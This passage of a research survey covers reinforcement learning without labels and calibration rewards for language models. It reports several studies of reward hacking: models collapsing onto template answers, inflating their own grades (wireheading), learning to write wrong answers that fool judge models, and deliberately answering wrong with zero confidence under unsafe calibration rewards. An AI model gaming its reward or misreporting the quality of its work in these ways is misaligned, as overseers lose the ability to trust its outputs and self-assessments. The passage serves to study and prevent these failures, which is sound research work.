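If two possible next tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy H is 0.69. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, H is 0.33. An entropy reward is the negative of the average H over a response, so it is higher when the model's probabilities are concentrated on fewer tokens. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. Neither reward requires several answers to the same question or a final answer that a program can read.

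Models can also raise these rewards through shortcuts. He and colleagues found that models trained on the raw probability of their responses tended to write very short ones. This makes sense because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Models trained to lower entropy often padded their responses with repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next token is almost certain, so more repetition lowers the average entropy.

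He et al. tested five rewards of this general kind, including majority voting, while varying four training settings. In nearly every run, accuracy rose and then fell. Better settings delayed the fall, but only until about step 1,000 at best.

They also offer a theory. If p is the share of rollouts that give the majority answer, the best policy for a single update raises it to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

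where β is the weight of the KL penalty. In other words, an update can multiply the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β). If it doubled them each time, odds of 5 to 3 for the answer 53 would become 10 to 3 and then 20 to 3, and its share would rise from 63% to 77% and then 87%. He and colleagues call this sharpening, since the model becomes surer of whatever it already favoured.

The proof assumes that each problem's majority answer never changes. If so, accuracy would settle at the share of problems whose initial majority answer was right, which is usually higher than the accuracy of single attempts. Sharpening therefore explains the early gains better than it explains the template answer, which replaces the original majority answers with a new one.

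Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, tried to make the reward harder to exploit by scoring the reasoning as well. They split each solution into steps and checked which candidate answer the model assigned the highest probability after each step. A solution earned more reward if its steps favoured its own final answer early and consistently. On 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% with this method and 51.8% with GRPO using labelled data. The comparison works only while the model still produces competing answers, so they added a bonus for less predictable reasoning.

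### Why wrong votes can still help

Sharpening doesn't fully explain why training on votes also corrects answers to problems the model has never practised, since a vote on one problem can't contain more information about the right answer than the model's own attempts do. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B on votes and looked at 66 of the hardest problems in a separate test, all of which the base model's majority answer got wrong. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce.

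Their explanation starts from all problems sharing one set of weights. An update adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems, and in their measurements a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the vote on the counting problem is wrong, the update contains a small push towards 53 and a much larger combined push from the rest of the batch. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority answer was wrong on 76. By a first-order estimate, the update from the votes still made right answers more likely on 82% of those.

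What matters, then, is whether the errors add up. Let R be the size of the part of the update that points away from the labelled update's direction, relative to the size of the labelled update. Wilson and colleagues derive

R² = ε · k² · [1 + (εB − 1)·ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)·ρ_g]

where B is the number of problems in the batch, ε is the share with a wrong majority, and k is the typical size of an error relative to a correct contribution. The two alignments, ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the correct contributions, measure how far the contributions of different problems point the same way.

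For a batch of 256 with 30% wrong votes, k = 1, and ρ_g = 0.02 (close to a value they measured), R is about 0.22 if the errors have nothing in common (ρ_e = 0), and a larger batch would shrink it towards zero. If ρ_e is 0.1, R is about 0.65, and no batch size brings it much lower.

To test this, the researchers computed the updates that different rewards would produce from the same Qwen3-1.7B responses. The table shows how closely the direction of each update matches that of the labelled update, after correction for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, though the correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.

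| Reward | Agreement with labelled update |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| Answer key, 20% of rewards flipped at random | 1.01 |
| Answer key, 20% flipped according to response length | 0.29 |
| Answer key, 31% flipped according to response length | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, corrected for length | 0.97 |
| Response length alone | −0.42 |

The second and third rows have the same number of errors but very different effects. Flipping rewards by length penalizes long correct responses and rewards short wrong ones, so the errors on every problem push the model towards shorter responses. Confidence rewards have a milder version of this fault because they favour confident responses on every problem, whether or not the confidence is warranted.

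This fits well with another experiment by He and colleagues, who trained a model on a single problem with entropy as the reward, and did this separately for each of 25 problems. Training changed the correctness of the model's preferred answer on only three of them. With one problem per batch, updates from other problems could not offset a mistake.

The theory covers a single update, and the claims about many updates are cautious. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on the full 500-problem test rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes as the reward and to 84.5% with the answer key. Errors from successive steps were slightly correlated, so they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. The runs were too short to reach a collapse. If the theory also holds during a collapse, a template answer is the worst kind of error, because it pushes the model in the same direction on every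 problem and a larger batch does not protect against it.

### Which models benefit

Most of the successes above come from Qwen models, and Wilson and colleagues point to evidence that these models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With 1,024 training problems, majority voting improved only Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B gained for a while on science, then collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

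Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had more success with Llama. Training on 7,500 MATH problems with majority voting as the reward raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 39.2% to 46.8% on the 500-problem test. The two teams used different training problems and settings, so the claim that only specialized models benefit is probably too strong. In both teams' experiments, majority voting failed when training went on long enough.

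Rahman and colleagues traced the difference between models to whether the written reasoning supports the answer, which another language model judged for each response. Llama gave more varied responses than Qwen and reached a high training reward sooner, but many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't justify them. The researchers interpret this as a sign that Llama was memorizing answers.

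They then intervened, as Gandhi and colleagues had done with Countdown, by training the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 problems with long worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. Majority-vote training then produced real gains, but not when the earlier training had used the same problems with only the final solutions. The gains were largest when the model had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, although that text did not make majority-vote training work without the worked reasoning.

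How long a model trains before collapse may predict how much it would gain from labelled training. In seven base models trained on majority votes, He and colleagues recorded the step at which the reward almost stopped matching the truth, which ranged from 34 to 383. The model that collapsed first gained only 0.4 points on AIME 2024 from ordinary labelled training, while the one that lasted longest gained 17.1. They suggest using a short majority-vote run to choose which base model to put through expensive labelled training.

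### Slowing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop early. A labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point, though this reintroduces a small external check. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen either with labels or by how strongly the votes agreed, and saw no collapse in three passes. Finally, they collected all the votes from the base model before training. A template answer then gets no reward unless it happens to match the stored label, and training stayed stable with results similar to SRT's.

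In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang and colleagues look for a middle way between votes that never change and votes that the model in training controls. Version I uses two wordings of each question, with a separate 32-billion-parameter model doing the rewording. The vote on one wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other. Version II takes the votes from a teacher, a copy of the model that follows it slowly:

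teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · current model

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At first the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each step, and by the end only 0.01%. If the model suddenly starts answering 0, the teacher still votes for 142 and the zeros earn nothing. Version III combines the two ideas.

The table gives the percentage of 500 MATH problems solved after training on 14,000 problems from DAPO.

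| Source of reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.2 | 72.4 | 39.2 |
| Answer key | 83.6 | 86.6 | 49.4 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 | 82.0 | 42.4 |
| Entropy | 76.6 | 79.4 | 44.0 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 78.6 | 42.8 |
| Co-rewarding I | 73.8 | 78.4 | 46.0 |
| Co-rewarding II | 77.8 | 80.6 | 49.8 |
| Co-rewarding III | 79.2 | 81.6 | 48.6 |

Version I was stable on the easier MATH problems but still collapsed on DAPO. Rewording doesn't remove the shortcut, since a model can answer 0 to both wordings. Version II stayed stable on both collections. It beat plain majority voting for all three models and matched the answer key for Llama, but trailed it by about six points for the Qwen models. Self-certainty had the best label-free score for Qwen3-8B on this test, but on easier school problems it left the same model at 77.6%, against 94.0% for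 version II.

With the teacher, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose steadily during training. It stayed nearly flat when the researchers froze the teacher, and plain majority voting ended with almost no correct labels. Their frozen-teacher runs also scored lower than version II, a less encouraging result than Shafayat and colleagues got with stored votes. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen base model were nearly as accurate as current votes but gave a much weaker push in the right direction. Frozen labels seem to make training more stable but somewhat less effective.

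A slow teacher does not change the best strategy. The reward would still be perfect if both teacher and model answered 0 to everything, so the method works by making that state hard to reach. The training curves cover roughly 300 steps, too few to show that the teacher and model never reach it.

### When the model writes its own grade

Asking the model to judge its own answer is more flexible than voting, which requires answers that a program can compare, and it can work when checking is easy. He et al. trained two small Qwen models on the number game Countdown and had each model judge whether its own expressions reached the target. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept improving at the game. It did much better than with an entropy reward. He et al. class this reward as external because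 the arithmetic has a definite answer, although the verdict still came from the model.

A summary has no such calculation to repeat. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) considers a model that writes a response and grades it from 0 to 1, with the grade as its reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves and neglected food.

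Their formal argument is short. Suppose a top grade is always available, and that honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1. Future rewards count for less by a factor γ at each step. A model that always gives itself the top grade earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If the model works honestly for one step and then maximizes its reward, it earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Awarding the top grade earns at least 1 − r more, so it is always better. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. It identifies the best strategy under the reward, but whether training finds that strategy has to be tested by experiment.

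Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. There were three conditions:

- In Control, the model gave no grade, and an external score was the reward.
- In Honest, the model graded itself, but the reward ignored the grade and used the external score.
- In Selfgrade, the grade was the reward.

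Control and Selfgrade used the same instructions, so any difference between them comes from whether the model's grade determined its reward. When Llama wrote summaries under Selfgrade, its reward rose to nearly 1 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Average grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Grade inflation doesn't always replace learning, since Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

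In the Honest condition, grades for summaries also exceeded accuracy, by about 0.55, though nothing rewarded a high grade. On the other two tasks, the Honest grades were about right or too low. The excess on summaries may come from how accuracy was measured. It was a ROUGE score, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores poorly. Accuracy was near 0.20, which implies an average grade of about 0.75, and that may be reasonable for a decent summary. The measure can't explain the gap between Honest and Selfgrade as easily, because both conditions used it.

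The models were small and the manipulation was the simplest one possible. A larger model might inflate its grades more subtly, or not at all. Africa and Ting also warn that removing the grade from the reward may not be enough if the model understands how people use its grades, for example to decide whether to deploy it.

### The hidden-anchor audit

Judged by reward alone, the model in these experiments improves steadily. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) introduces an audit to expose the gap between reward and correctness. The audit uses a "hidden anchor", a set of known answers that neither the model nor the judge ever sees and that plays no part in training.

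A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, then judged which were correct. DPO then trained the model to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones, and the process ran twice. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers judged correct rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

The model had become better at writing wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 0.65 to 0.91. These answers were tidy and slightly shorter than before, with arithmetic mistakes but no obvious tricks. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded true correctness, the judge's inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about three points, so the judge was the cause.

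If a is the accuracy, f the false-positive rate and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

(1 − a)·f − a·m

which can never exceed 1 − a. At an accuracy of 0.20 and a false-positive rate of 0.91, the first term is 0.73, nearly the whole gap. A model that is usually right has few wrong answers to pass off. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without extended reasoning. When it could reason, it began at 84% and the gap was only 0.09. The headline result therefore describes a model working well beyond its ability, which is also where people would most want training without labels.

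Other judges didn't help much. A Gemma model accepted 92% of the wrong answers after training, up from 76%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen accepted 77%. A panel of three judges from different companies still accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree. Zhou then used the panel as the training reward, and the model learned to write answers that all three accepted. A fourth judge, not used in training, also accepted wrong answers more often. With Gemma as the model in training, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

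### Committing to an answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve the problem again before deciding, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. He then made it write down its own final answer before comparing, and accept the candidate answer only if the two matched. This false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases.

In the counting problem, a judge that reads "33 + 20 = 53" and then recalculates may follow the same two steps and find nothing wrong. If it has already written 47, it has to reject 53. More generally, a judge whose answer doesn't depend on the candidate can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The actual rate of 71.9% was about ten times that, so the judge's supposed recalculation must have depended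 heavily on what it had read.

Zhou also used this kind of verdict as the training reward, and hid the candidate answer from the judge while it solved the problem. With this remedy, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the model's accuracy stayed essentially flat.

Committing first also requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it improved the verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge and worsened those of a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own programs were mostly wrong. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found the same problem with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and the best-scoring programs seeded the next batch, with no training involved.

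One task was to merge overlapping intervals. Under ordinary judging, at least 90 of the 96 programs in each of two runs were wrong but scored well. They merged the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, which don't touch, and the judge praised the line that caused the error. When the judge committed to its own program before judging, no wrong programs scored well. On a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, the judge's own program accepted badly formed input. The number of wrong programs that scored well rose from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75 in the runs where the judge committed first. In one run, the programs ended exactly as accurate as the judge's flawed answer.

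Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, tested only four small tasks, and two of them were too easy to show anything. One easy precaution from the study is to test the judge beforehand by having it attempt the tasks and scoring its answers against hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its success in judging that task may have depended on committing to a good answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time and was rarely fooled even under ordinary judging.

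Another problem arises if the judge is a copy of the model in training and works under the same conditions. Accepting an answer because it matches the copy's answer is then close to SRT with a single vote, and a model that always answers 0 would again match its copy and have its answers accepted. Zhou's setup avoided this because the judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out, while the model in training, without extended reasoning, solved about 20%. Zhou notes that the guarantee weakens when the judge and the model make the same mistakes.

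Committing first also requires a final answer that a program can match. Africa and Ting's summaries don't have one, because two good summaries of the same article can share few words. Proofs don't have one either, since two correct proofs of a theorem may have almost nothing in common. From November 2025, researchers trained verifiers to judge proofs.

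## July 2025 onward: scoring stated confidence against the truth

A model rewarded for its confidence can increase its reward by becoming more confident, whether or not it is right. Other researchers kept using the correct answers, and graded both the model's answer and its stated confidence against them.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the year in which an obscure bridge opened. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Their paper is about the benchmarks developers use to compare models, but the usual reward in GRPO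 has the same form, so the argument also applies to training.

Their example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when they deducted a point for every wrong answer.

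The remedy, long used in school exams, is to give partial credit for abstaining or deduct points for errors. If abstaining earns partial credit t, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. Giving 0 for abstaining and deducting t/(1 − t) for an error has the same effect. With t at 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance earns −0.2. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. Current models adjusted poorly, and when abstaining earned 75% or 90% credit, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

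### What correctness-only training does to confidence

The incentive to guess explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it then claims to be sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this overconfidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a reward for correctness alone. It answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37. These two numbers add up to 1, as they would if the model always claimed certainty, and nearly all its stated confidences were above 90%. Its AUROC was 0.50, meaning that using its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones would work no better than chance.

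The base model's calibration error was higher, at 0.53, because it was just as confident but right less often. Correctness-only training therefore improved calibration on HotpotQA by raising accuracy. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, separate the two effects with a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO on mathematics and averaged the results over five tests. Overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when they read the model's confidence from its token probabilities. The confidence the model stated in words was far too high before training. Training reduced this overconfidence from 0.426 to 0.363, but also made the stated confidence less informative, with AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53. The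 common claim that correctness-only training makes models overconfident therefore depends on how confidence is measured.

Ma and colleagues also argue that overconfidence follows from the reward itself, because the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But they prove only that this is one of the best policies, since a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward.

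### Proper scoring rules and a forerunner

Scoring confidence against the answer key takes some care. The obvious method is to subtract the gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average gap is

0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q

which is smallest when q is 1. A model that wanted to lose as little as possible would claim to be certain.

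A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Squaring the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) makes the rule proper. This is the Brier score, which Kadavath and colleagues had used to measure calibration. The logarithmic score is also proper. For a stated confidence q, it gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p.

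*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, March 2025) trained models on the logarithmic score. The model first answered a trivia question. The researchers then froze the answer and had the model state a confidence from 0 to 10, rewarding only the tokens of that confidence. They kept the probability used in the score slightly away from 0 and 1, because log 0 is minus infinity and a single fully confident mistake would otherwise have received an infinite penalty.

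On trivia questions, Llama-3-8B's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier using the model's internal activations had an equally low calibration error but a lower AUROC, 0.82. The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of questions. Calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on common-sense questions, though AUROC on the latter rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

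Freezing the answers kept them from getting worse, but it also kept the model from learning to answer better. The next step was to train the model's answers and its stated confidence together.

### RLCR: correctness minus the squared gap

In July 2025, Damani and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

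R = Y − (q − Y)²

In the table of four rollouts on the counting problem, RLCR would give a reward of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 for answering 47 with 70% confidence, and −0.81 for answering 53 with 90% confidence. With 30% confidence, the wrong answer would receive only −0.09. The model can therefore learn even from a question it always gets wrong. If two rollouts answer 53 with 90% confidence and two with 30%, a reward for correctness alone gives all four an advantage of zero, while RLCR reinforces the two with lower confidence.

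To find the best confidence to state, suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 and one with a 90% chance earns 0.81, so a likelier answer always earns more. If likelier answers didn't earn more, a model might choose an answer that is certain to be wrong, because it could easily state the correct confidence of zero.

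Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also trained separate models on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model that learned to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. (The researchers trained two versions of this classifier, and the figures are for whichever did better on other subjects.)

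| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets (%) | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| None | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
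| Correctness only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2 | 0.08 | 43.8 | 0.18 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with correctness-only training, and accuracy was less than a point lower with RLCR. The classifier did nearly as well but required running a second large model. RLCR was less effective with a newer base model, Qwen3-8B, reducing the calibration error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

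Calibration is much worse on unfamiliar subjects. An average gap of 0.21 is still large, and when the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its stated confidences often added up to more than 100%. Averages can also hide poor calibration. The model rewarded only for correctness claims 85% to 100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions that every model got about 90% right.

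The warm-up in the last row was brief supervised training on 500 solutions, for which DeepSeek-R1 had written analyses of possible errors. It gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects by about seven points. When the researchers read the model's responses, they found that it often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently a habit from mathematics. They had first suspected that it had forgotten what it knew. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy on other subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.18 to 0.21.

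Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward rather than from having the model write about its doubts. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.09. The correctness-only model's error was 0.34 even when the researchers prompted it to write such an analysis.

They also compared RLCR with training that gives 0.5 credit for abstaining, the kind of exam credit that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Accuracy was the same as with RLCR, but the calibration error was 0.31. A single threshold only teaches a model to judge whether an answer's chance of being correct is above or below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a model should answer whether it is 55% or 99% sure.

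### How a heavier penalty rewards wrong answers

If calibration matters a great deal, it seems natural to increase the penalty for getting it wrong. Suppose we double it:

R = Y − 2(q − Y)²

The best confidence to state is still p, but the average reward for an honest answer is now

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

This is negative whenever p is below one half. A model can always earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, since its confidence is then perfectly accurate.

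| Chance of being right | Honest answer, RLCR | Honest answer, doubled penalty | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

With a penalty k times as large as RLCR's, a deliberate mistake is the better choice whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, so RLCR's own k of 1 is the largest safe value. Adding the logarithmic score to a reward for correctness causes a similar problem, because the penalty for doubt about a right answer has no limit. A deliberate mistake is then better whenever p is below about 65%.

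Damani and colleagues demonstrated this in a small game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. With the logarithmic version of the reward, the model soon answered −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but 0% accuracy. With RLCR, it was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. This collapse did not occur with the logarithmic version on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

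### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this exploit confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. They let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A reward is safe if it meets three conditions:

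1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c for every c between 0 and 1.
2. This common value, h(c), is never positive.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

A proper scoring rule requires the first condition. Honesty is best only if the slope of p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c) is zero at c = p, and rearranging that equation gives the condition. The second condition ensures that, as confidence grows, the score never falls when the model is right (f) and never rises when it is wrong (g). It also makes c = p a maximum instead of a minimum.

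The third condition rules out deliberate mistakes. For an honest model, the average reward changes with the chance of being right at a rate of f(c) − g(c), which by the second condition never falls as c rises. If this difference isn't negative at the lowest confidence, it isn't negative at any confidence, so a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward.

For RLCR, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², so h(c) = −2 for every c, and both rewards are 0 at c = 0. RLCR therefore only just meets the third condition. With the doubled penalty, f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0, so a right answer with very low confidence earns less than a wrong answer with the same confidence.

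Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to abstention. Take an exam in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). A model with confidence c should answer if t is below c. If we average the results over every t, with weight w(t), we get

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt

Any positive weighting that keeps the first integral finite gives a safe reward. The weighting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives exactly RLCR's f and g. RLCR is therefore equivalent to giving the exam that Kalai and colleagues recommend at every possible penalty at once, with more weight on the lenient penalties.

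Safe rewards can still penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. RLCR penalizes a model equally for being 20 points overconfident or 20 points underconfident. Tan and colleagues designed other safe rewards that penalize one error more than the other, and models trained with them mostly leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as the theory predicts.

All this assumes that a program can tell whether the answer is right. (When nothing can check a verdict, a model may gain by bluffing, as work from November 2025 found.)

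### What happened with unsafe rewards

Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with safe and unsafe rewards on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, and on two collections of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent for HotpotQA and for DeepMath-103K, the mathematics collection with the largest effects.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, medium | DeepMath, hard |
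|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 41.9 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy by a relative 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, though the drop in percentage points was largest on medium questions. The larger relative drops on harder questions fit the theory, in which giving up earns more reward than trying only when the chance of success is low. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The logarithmic version reduced accuracy more, as expected from its higher threshold.

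On DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. The model had been getting 39% to 53% of these problems right, so under the doubled penalty, giving up scored better on average than trying on many of them, and the model may have learned to give up on all of them. But the threshold alone doesn't predict what a model will do. On the hard problems in BigMath, the third collection, the model's success rate was only 32%, and it stayed at 32% under the doubled penalty. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to explain when the exploit appears.

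A partial exploit like the one on HotpotQA is harder to notice, because a model's overall accuracy can rise throughout training if it learns to solve more easy questions while giving up on hard ones.

Most of the safe rewards gave about the same accuracy as rewarding correctness alone. The clear exception was a hybrid of the squared and logarithmic scores, which meets all three conditions. Accuracy with it fell to 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems, 20 points below correctness-only training. The conditions describe which policy earns the most reward and don't guarantee that training will reach it. An unsafe reward also doesn't always lead to the exploit. One logarithmic reward was unsafe only when confidence fell below about half a percent, and it showed no sign of the exploit.

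### Does the confidence follow surface cues?

One objection to these results is that a model could state accurate confidences without examining its reasoning. Chae and colleagues' solver wrote longer responses to harder tasks after self-play, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. A model that learned to state lower confidence after a long solution would improve its score under any proper scoring rule, because these rules reward using any cue that predicts mistakes.

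Some of Damani and colleagues' findings support this suspicion. In mathematics, the RLCR model's analyses were generic and often didn't refer to particular steps in the solution, even though its confidence was fairly well calibrated. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, using either RLCR responses with the stated confidences removed or the correctness-only model's responses, which contained no analysis. Small classifiers did better with the RLCR responses, so the analyses contained useful information, although it could have been as simple as a doubtful tone. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did equally well with either, so it could find similar information in the solution itself.

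But length can't explain everything. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' models still reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia questions, which they answered without long reasoning. The confidence of Damani and colleagues' model also depended on something in the solution, not just on how hard the question looked. It varied more across 16 solutions to the same question than across 16 assessments of a single solution.

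A cue that predicts mistakes is useful to a user whether or not it amounts to self-knowledge, but it may stop predicting them on new subjects. The confidence of the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA ranked answers about as well on other datasets (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69), but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Whatever the model relied on carried over, but the level of confidence was often wrong. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiments, the ranking itself got worse on other subjects.

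A direct test would lengthen a solution without changing its argument and see whether the stated confidence moved. Even if it didn't, the model might be relying on other cues, such as how familiar the topic is. The answer key can show that a confidence is accurate, but not how the model arrived at it. (From October 2025, researchers also rewarded confidence for matching the model's internal uncertainty.)

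### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

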